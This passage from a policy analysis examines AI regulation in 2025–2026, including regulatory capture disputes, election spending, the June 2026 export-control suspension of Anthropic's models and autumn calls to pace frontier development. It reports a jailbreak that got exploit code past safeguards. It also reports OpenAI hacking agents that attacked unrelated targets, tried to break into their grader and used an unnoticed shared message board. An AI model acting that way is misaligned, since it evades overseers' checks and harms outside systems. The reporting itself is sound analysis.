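| Small developer | $50 million | 20 percent | Nothing |

Without the exemption, the small developer probably closes. If half of its sales then go to the leader, the leader gains $25 million in revenue. At a profit margin of 40 percent, that is $10 million in profit, which equals what the rule costs the leader. If a second small developer also closes, the leader makes more from the rule than it spends. A company's willingness to pay for a rule therefore does not always show that it is sincere, since it may recover the money through sales gained from competitors that close.

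SB 53 would be a very poor way to crush start-ups, because the exemption stops this strategy from working on the smallest firms, which now have a $10 million advantage over the leader. Its main duties also apply only to developers that have trained a model above a computing threshold, so a company with high revenue but only modest models is not subject to them either.

The challenger in the middle row is worse off. Its burden as a share of revenue is about 17 times the leader's, and it comes just as the company is becoming a serious competitor. Still, few companies with $600 million in revenue would close because of a cost equal to 1.7 percent of revenue, and a transparency law as light as SB 53 might cost well under $10 million.

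Delay could hurt the challenger far more than paperwork would. Suppose it spends $1 billion a year and has almost nothing to sell until it releases its first frontier model. If a mandatory test delays that release by two months, it spends about $170 million while it waits. The leader may have to wait just as long to release its next model, but it can keep selling its current one.

How a testing rule affects competition depends on where legislators set the threshold. A rule that covers only the best models slows the leaders and gives other companies time to catch up. A lower threshold can also slow the challengers, who are less able to absorb the delay. Anthropic's June 2026 framework set its computing threshold at a tenth of SB 53's and would have covered companies with very large research budgets even if they had no revenue. This has a safety rationale, because a laboratory without customers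 can still build a dangerous model, but it would also cover well-funded newcomers that might one day compete with Anthropic.

A threshold can also cover more companies over time without anyone changing it. Ball warns that because the frontier advances so quickly, a threshold that covers a few giant models today will later cover many ordinary ones, and with them smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He would rather regulate companies than models. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 partly does this, because cheaper computing does not push a small company over it.

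Sacks's accusation has the most substance where regulation affects open-weight developers. Mandatory testing would burden them most, because users can remove their models' safeguards. Revenue thresholds don't protect these developers once they are large.

### The argument resumes in August 2026

Sacks discussed open models again in July 2026, when he was no longer AI adviser but still sat on government technology committees. Some critics were calling Chinese open-weight models tainted by the theft of American technology. Sacks said that treating them as tainted would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, because many American companies build on them, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026).

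In August the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokeswoman called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei himself did not directly deny it. The claim is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei wants.

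Amodei answered the general charge in a long post on X. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He argued that both California bills "completely exempt" companies below a certain size, and Anthropic had objected that SB 1047 set the limit too low. The federal testing Anthropic wants would be stricter for the most capable models than for less capable ones. The record supports him on start-ups, except that "completely" is slightly too strong for SB 53, under which a smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold still has some lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

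He also argued that AI concentrates power with or without regulation. More computing power improves performance, so the richest developers pull ahead, and open-weight models only shift some of the advantage to whoever owns the most chips. This is a fair reply to the claim that an unregulated market would stay competitive, but it doesn't rule out that regulation would concentrate the market further.

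Amodei added that he supports Hassabis's idea for a body like FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight and is funded by fees from the firms it supervises. Such a body could hire experts faster than a government department. By Stigler's reasoning, it would also be unusually easy to capture, because the industry would supply its money and most of its knowledge.

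Sacks dismissed any agency as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval while China pressed ahead. These objections concern the effects of regulation and would hold even if Anthropic's motives were pure. Kahn replied that people want drivers to have licences. He also pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although big chains find compliance easier. The restaurant comparison is reassuring about regulation in general but less so about frontier AI, where the loss of two or three developers would leave very few.

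Anthropic has more commercial reason to want protection than when Sacks first made the charge. Its annualised revenue rose from $7 billion in October 2025 to a reported $65 billion in August 2026. The $10 million rule in the example would cost it about 0.015 percent of that revenue. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that unless this growth continues, the company needs AI to remain an oligopoly.

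Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for thinking that AI needs no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

### What researchers have found about industry influence

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry influences it. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials think about. Thirteen named direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten named the industry's influence over academic research, and nine named its control of information. The experts worried most about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that favoured some goals over others.

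Seventeen interviews are a small sample, and they record what experts believe, not what companies achieved. The findings also fit only part of Sacks's account. Clark's essay is a clear case of agenda-setting, as are Huang's assurances that the risk is zero. But the experts mainly feared that such influence would lead to too little regulation, while Sacks fears it will lead to too much.

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge go further in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), arguing that companies can use safety work itself to keep regulators away. When a developer publishes its own tests and alignment methods, officials can cite them, and attention moves from binding rules to voluntary standards that the industry controls. Anthropic's thresholds for biological risk show how this could happen, since the company writes and applies them and has reworded one. But Anthropic has also asked for outside testers with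 legal powers, which is hard to explain as a way of avoiding oversight. Yew and Judge explain how safety work can keep regulators away, but they do not measure how often it does.

In a 2025 article on AI safety and regulatory capture, Metcalf argues that safety rules for AI have broad support but are open to capture, like other rules on new technologies. The organisations with the most to gain or lose have the strongest reasons to shape them. This is a reason to design safety rules carefully, whether the companies involved want strict rules or lax ones.

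The most awkward observation for Sacks comes from a paper by Ball, who also distrusts a central AI regulator. He writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent decades" and have more often found ways to profit from existing rules. Ball later worked in the Trump White House, where he helped write its AI Action Plan, so he had no obvious reason to favor Anthropic.

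One exception is Mark Zuckerberg's 2021 suggestion that websites should keep their legal protection for what users post only if they had systems for finding unlawful material, which Facebook had and many smaller sites did not. Another is Altman's 2023 request for licences. But he dropped that proposal within two years, and a company counting on an entry barrier would have had good reason to keep pressing for it.

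Ball worries more about other lobbies. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies all stand to lose business to AI, and a powerful agency would give them one place to ask for restrictions. For instance, a rule that a licensed professional must check every piece of legal or medical advice from an AI model would protect professionals' incomes as well as their clients and patients. Ball instead proposes competing private regulators, which developers could voluntarily join in return for protection from some lawsuits. His proposal includes safeguards against regulators lowering their standards to attract developers, but a company that can choose its regulator has a clear reason to choose a lenient one.

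Dickinson would avoid regulatory capture by writing as few new laws as possible. He argues that laws made for one technology favour the incumbents who help to write them, whereas the existing law of negligence, fraud and contract applies to everybody and has no agency to capture. That works tolerably well when an AI model's output defames somebody, because the victim can sue and the company can pay, but it works badly for a plague, because a court could act only after the deaths and no company could pay the damages.

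### The money on both sides

If companies wanted to buy rules, or the absence of rules, they had an opportunity in the 2026 elections. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That is less than Anthropic's revenue for half a day at its August rate.

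The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026.

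Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the network, in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Sledge notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's money on elections. The gift can still help campaigns indirectly, because covering salaries and research frees other donors' money for elections.

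By late June, Anthropic's allies had outspent their opponents in these contests. Groups that favour safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and groups that favour lighter rules $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Much of the money went on the New York Democratic primary in which Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Estimates of what his AI-funded supporters spent range from about $15 million for Public First alone to the nearly $19 million that Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported for three groups together. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

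Meta concentrated on state politics, where most AI laws were coming from. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker of public filings, had found only $1.9 million from Meta by 22 June, but state disclosure rules vary, so the count is likely incomplete.

Meta also spends by far the most of these companies on ordinary lobbying. It spent roughly $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, compared with about $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic. These totals cover all lobbying subjects, and Meta lobbies on many besides AI, including child safety and privacy.

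The spending had little visible effect in November. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

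A high win rate is weak evidence of a political committee's influence. Leading the Future's candidates won 25 of their first 26 decided primaries, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's committees raised their success rates by giving modest sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. She found that in competitive races, most of the crypto and AI money went to candidates who lost.

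The results also do not show what voters think of AI safety laws. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported lost, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures the same night. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger about data centres, which neither network had made its main subject.

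The money may have deterred legislators as well as influenced elections. A legislator who saw $8 million spent in New York to defeat the author of one AI bill might decide not to write another. White thinks much of the crypto industry's power in Congress came from this kind of fear, and that its losses in November have weakened it.

### Capture by preventing rules

Sacks used "regulatory capture" in its most familiar sense, to mean a company writing rules to keep competitors out. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2013 book on the subject, describe another kind, corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens or removes rules to benefit itself at the public's expense. The record on AI contains more attempts at corrosive capture. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, and several companies lobbied for the ten-year ban on state laws. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want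 for their midterm millions* that the super PACs backed by OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who propose them.

The imbalance has a good economic reason. An entry barrier helps a few established firms and hurts start-ups, chip makers and investors, so any attempt to create one splits the industry. Having no rule saves almost every AI company money, so they can easily work together to block one. Blocking a law is also easier than passing one, since an American bill can be stopped in committee, in either chamber or by a governor's veto.

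However, opposing a bill is not in itself regulatory capture. Some AI bills would do more harm than good, and a company that says so may be right as well as self-interested. Sacks and Andreessen would say that this describes their position, and that the public gets cheaper and better AI when a bad law fails. Anthropic can likewise say that the public benefits from the laws it supports. Testing either claim requires working out who would bear the harm and whether the rule would reduce it, which is much harder than finding out who paid the lobbyists.

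Companies can also combine the two methods by writing a weak federal rule that overrides stronger state ones. Leading the Future's goal of a light national rulebook comes close to this, as did the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026. That draft is better evidence of capture than anything Sacks cited in 2025, but it suggests that the company sought too little regulation, whereas he accused it of seeking too much.

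## June 2026: the US government begins to control model releases

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its two most capable models off the market, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of a new one. Congress had passed no law on releasing AI models, and on 2 June the president had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

### The order of 2 June

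The government's change of course began in April, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The most dangerous are "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Anthropic gave up sales by holding the model back from wide release, which makes this warning more credible than a forecast.

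Trump declined to sign a first draft of the order because he found it too regulatory, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on LessWrong. The draft gave the government 90 days to review a new model, and the version he signed on 2 June gives it 30.

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The general public would get the model after these partners.

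Trump justified these measures by citing "new national security considerations". He did not mention any company, executive's warning or test result. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the same reasons and adds that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Neither document mentions biological weapons, job losses or autonomous weapons. The government acted because of the risk of cyberattacks, which Amodei had discussed only briefly in January.

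Outsiders have explained the order in two ways. The America First Policy Institute presents it as a way to standardise what companies were already doing, such as OpenAI's programme for giving cyber defenders early access. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, traces it to Anthropic's Mythos announcement. Both explanations can be right, and the announcement probably got officials' attention, even though they did not cite it.

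Much of the order deals with software security rather than model releases. It creates a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to fix first, and it helps rural hospitals and small banks get defensive tools. Like screening DNA orders, these measures protect against attackers regardless of which model they use, since no one can exploit a flaw once it is repaired.

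### The rules Amodei proposed on 10 June

Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step but thought such early actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. He argued that transparency laws had been a way to gather evidence for more precise rules, and that Mythos Preview had now supplied that evidence.

Amodei wanted mandatory tests for four risks, but Mythos had provided evidence of only one. For the other three he still relied on forecasts, writing for instance that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". Relying on forecasts is reasonable for biology, where attackers have such an advantage that proof may come too late to be useful if legislators wait for a biological equivalent of Mythos.

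Under his proposal, a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power goes to an outside evaluator, which tests it for the four risks. These include the automation of AI research, because it could speed up the other three. The government then uses the results to decide whether to block the model or reverse its release. The evaluator could be a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

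Amodei wanted to limit the blocking power to the four risks and to guard it against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He did not explain how in his essay, though Anthropic's accompanying framework listed court review as one safeguard. He was also open to harsher rules if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft.

The comparison with aircraft is more helpful on who should check models than on what they should check. An airliner either meets a published standard or fails it. A model's danger depends partly on its safeguards, and users keep finding new ways around them, known as jailbreaks. Anthropic does not think any developer can prevent all jailbreaks. An aviation-style regulator would therefore have to decide how serious a jailbreak must be to justify barring a model from use, and in June 2026 the industry had no agreed way to measure that.

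Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules "to lock in its own dominance". Testing delays could hurt challengers most, but two days later the government showed that the power to block releases can also hurt a leading company.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had classifiers that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defence.

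At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everybody.

A Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), said that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the limits were necessary. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said that his reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The two accounts are compatible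 because Lutnick named a danger but did not show that Fable or Mythos created it. He cited neither Anthropic's warnings nor any government test.

The evidence came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's account with the administration's side, given by David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials had acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

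Anthropic disputed almost all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking Fable to read some code and repair the flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described later tests in which eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, produced the same demonstration of an exploit. If those tests are right, Chinese intelligence could have used a Chinese model to get anything in Amazon's report that the directive kept from it.

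The government had a better argument about the safeguards. Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities. If Amazon's researchers had found a small gap, somebody else might find a larger one. Anthropic replied that it deliberately blocks many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's researchers had only got Fable to answer requests within that margin. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable before its release without finding a jailbreak that unlocked its dangerous abilities in general.

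Some of those testers worked for the US government. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable and approved its release, according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's researchers at CAISI later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department withdrew a model that its own experts thought well protected. The government has published nothing that would let outsiders check this.

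iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked for the restrictions to end. Defenders had lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, while attackers still had the older models.

### Licensing without a licensing law

Export controls were written for things like machine tools and chips, but three features made the directive possible. They cover "technology", which can include information as well as goods. They treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. And the Commerce Department can immediately require a single company to get a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter, without public notice or a general rule. The department had often used such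 letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

For most products, a company that needs an export licence can keep selling at home without one. Anthropic couldn't, because it would have had to separate American from foreign users immediately. It therefore needed an export licence to sell the model at all.

The disclaimer in the June order did not prevent this. It said that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing requirement, but it left departments' existing legal authority untouched. The Center for American Progress calls the directive "a stark contradiction" of the order. The directive contradicts the order's spirit, but Commerce claimed to be using a 2018 statute and did not need authority from the order.

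It is doubtful that the statute allows this. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely over the internet is not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict all foreigners, including Canadians.

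The government might answer that giving a rival access to a model amounts to giving it the model, because the rival can train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a stretch, because the same rules do not treat giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also notes that Anthropic has often warned about distillation by Chinese laboratories. Those warnings could support the government's legal argument against the company.

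An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, leaving little for a court to decide. The department can therefore try again with the same legal theory, which Rozenshtein, a law professor, had considered at least plausible.

### The models return and OpenAI waits

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, citing his letter, that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models after a new assessment of the risk that foreign powers would obtain them, and Fable was back on sale on 1 July.

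To satisfy Lutnick, Anthropic had added a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted more ordinary programming work. Anthropic also promised the government more early access to new models, staff to help test them and a large amount of computing power. These measures may be good ideas, and most of them extended earlier cooperation. But no published standard required them, so another developer could not tell which of them had satisfied Lutnick.

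On the same day as the partial return of Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared their names with officials beforehand. Altman called this "bad news", and RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as objecting to such a process as a "long-term default". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

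OpenAI could in theory have refused, because it received a request rather than an order. But it had just seen a competitor lose two models overnight. Once one company has been penalized, the government can get much the same result from the others with a request.

### A rulebook the public cannot read

On 4 August the White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, but decided not to publish it, so outsiders know about it only from leaks. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said that neither term had a clear definition.

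Developers' staff would have only limited access to a model while the government reviews it. This goes further than many public proposals, which deal only with release. It also addresses a danger of unreleased models, since one from OpenAI took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

Open-weight models appear to be exempt, since the framework expressly does not restrict them once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Chinese developers, whose models were the stated worry about foreign competition, therefore face no review and would have little reason to volunteer for one. The exemption could help smaller American laboratories that publish their models, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. The framework could more plausibly entrench the largest developers than the paperwork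 in SB 53 could, because start-ups can plan for SB 53's published threshold but not for a rule that only their largest competitors have seen.

Criticism came from both opponents and supporters of AI regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes most AI regulation, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the June order as an involuntary system of prior approval.

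In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and says it was still unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. A ban on sharing would directly affect safety, because the British government's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before release.

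Conner had proposed remedies in August in the article for the Center for American Progress. He accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the action against Anthropic may even have been legitimate. He wants the government to disclose such decisions, courts to review them and Congress to be able to overturn them. Without published rules, he argues, an administration could secretly name one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but it would be hard to detect under a secret framework. Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued in September to obtain the document.

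### Anthropic's motive after June

On a Wednesday, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block models. Two days later, the government used such a power on his company. The table compares his proposal with the government's action.

| | Order of 2 June | Directive of 12 June | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Binding, with criminal penalties | Binding |
| Risk | Cyberattacks | Use by foreign military intelligence | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research |
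| Who judges | NSA director, using a classified test | Commerce secretary, on unpublished evidence | Outside evaluator, then the government |
| Protection for the developer | It can decline to take part | It can apply for a licence or sue | Limits on favouritism, perhaps court review |

A company that wants a regulator to shield it from competition would normally choose one it can influence. By June, Anthropic had been in court against the administration for three months over the Pentagon's blacklisting, yet it still proposed that the government should be able to stop its products. This is evidence against the simplest version of Sacks's theory, but it is weak, because a bill would take time to pass and Amodei had asked for protection against this kind of treatment.

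On the evening of the directive, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This was weaker evidence of sincerity than it would have been earlier, because the directive had changed the company's interests. Before 12 June, a law letting the government block models would have added a constraint on Anthropic, but afterwards it would have replaced a worse one, since officials would have had to produce evidence and follow a procedure. OpenAI's interests changed in the same way, which may help to explain why Altman, who was still fighting mandatory approval in June, was open to mandatory testing by the end of July.

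The government's motive is just as uncertain. Pete Hegseth responded to the directive by writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. But Amazon had no obvious reason to harm a company it had invested in. Officials also restricted OpenAI two weeks later and lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days, which would be odd if they wanted revenge. All of these facts would fit a real security concern that officials handled more harshly because it involved Anthropic.

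### When a warning becomes a licence to act

Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the finding of an unacceptable risk had "a factual basis in public record", given the models' reported abilities. Much of that record came from Anthropic, which calls Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. The company was poorly placed to complain when the government acted hastily on a danger the company itself had publicized. Warnings of a fast and catastrophic danger also make secrecy and speed seem reasonable, and officials are hardest to check when they act secretly and quickly.

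Some secrecy is reasonable because a published hacking test would help developers prepare for it and might give attackers ideas. But Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep the test classified and publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether they face review.

On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade him to lift the controls. A licensing statute would normally set the conditions for lifting controls in advance and require answers to the other questions.

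It would not settle how serious a jailbreak has to be. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. Amazon's discovery would score close to zero on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale seems sensible, but regulators would use it to judge the models of the companies writing it, and Anthropic proposed it just after losing an argument about severity.

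The best reason for letting officials act first and explain later is that a jailbreak that gave the public Mythos's full abilities could do damage within hours. Anthropic's June framework allowed for this with emergency orders that lapse unless a court upholds them. A 14-day limit would have ended the directive four days before Lutnick did, and a 30-day limit would have made no difference. Requiring officials to show a judge the Amazon report in the first week would have mattered more, because the dispute was about what that report proved.

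## The calls to slow AI development in autumn 2026

Amodei's June proposal would have let a government block a dangerous model after a company had built it. In September he went further and asked the industry to build more slowly, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him within days. Anthropic went public on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model.

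Supporters call this pacing, to distinguish it from a pause, which would stop development altogether.

### The letter, the attack and the resignations

On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI models do the research that produces their successors. Willison lists Amodei, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Amodei and Clark co-founded Anthropic, so its other employees risked little by signing.

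The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Ball, who distrusts central regulation of AI, also signed. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he said he had a temporary slowdown in mind, during which progress would still be much faster than it is today. Drake Thomas of Anthropic was more pessimistic. He put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 percent, but called the figure very approximate.

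Samuel Hammond, an economist, explained why such tools might be needed soon. When people did most of the research, months passed between models, and outsiders used that time to test each one and repair the software it could attack. If AI does all the research, that gap shrinks. Hammond extended the trend in release dates and found that it would reach roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027. He doubted that daily releases would make sense, but his argument holds as long as models arrive faster than anyone can test them.

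In the same month the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents tried to break into the "grader" that scored their performance. OpenAI then discovered that for months it had been training models with access to what was effectively a shared message board. Mowshowitz writes that it noticed this only because of the attack.

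Senator Bernie Sanders responded by writing to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg to demand an immediate pause. He quoted their companies' promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety procedures, and OpenAI and Meta had said in 2025 that they would halt development at a "critical" level of risk. OpenAI had just applied its critical threshold to a new model, Astra, and locked it down, but Altman still intended to release it soon.

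Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September. In *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, White quotes Coxon's fear that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". The Center for AI Safety reported that Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

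Resigning is stronger evidence of sincere concern than signing a letter because the person gives up more, particularly at a company about to sell shares. But two resignations from companies with thousands of staff do not show how many of their colleagues agree.

### Amodei's September plan

Amodei published his essay on 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable AI swarm that behaved no better could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

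Amodei's forecast puts the danger between March and September 2027. Few warnings give a date, but this one will still be hard to judge. He wrote "could", and if companies slow down as he asks and no harm occurs in 2027, it will be unclear whether the warning was wrong or the slowdown worked.

He also explained why he had not supported the pause that Musk and others demanded in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so studying their misbehaviour would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument about timing is reasonable, but it also excuses Anthropic for not slowing down during the three years in which it caught up with OpenAI.

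The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors lasting, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
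3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

The evaluators matter to the rest of the plan because companies cannot see each other's training. A company that promises to slow down cannot tell whether its rivals have done the same, and any company that suspects the others of cheating has a reason to cheat too.

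Altman agreed within a day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk posted, "Dario is right." Hassabis called the direction correct but thought parts of the plan needed another look. According to White, Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent evaluators but also wanted companies to spread AI's benefits faster, and warned against leaving control to "a handful of entities".

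### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly give customers less for their money, much as a cartel does when its members agree to produce less. Companies may still slow down, even at the same time, as long as each decides independently.

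Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Governments would have to permit the talks but would not have to join them.

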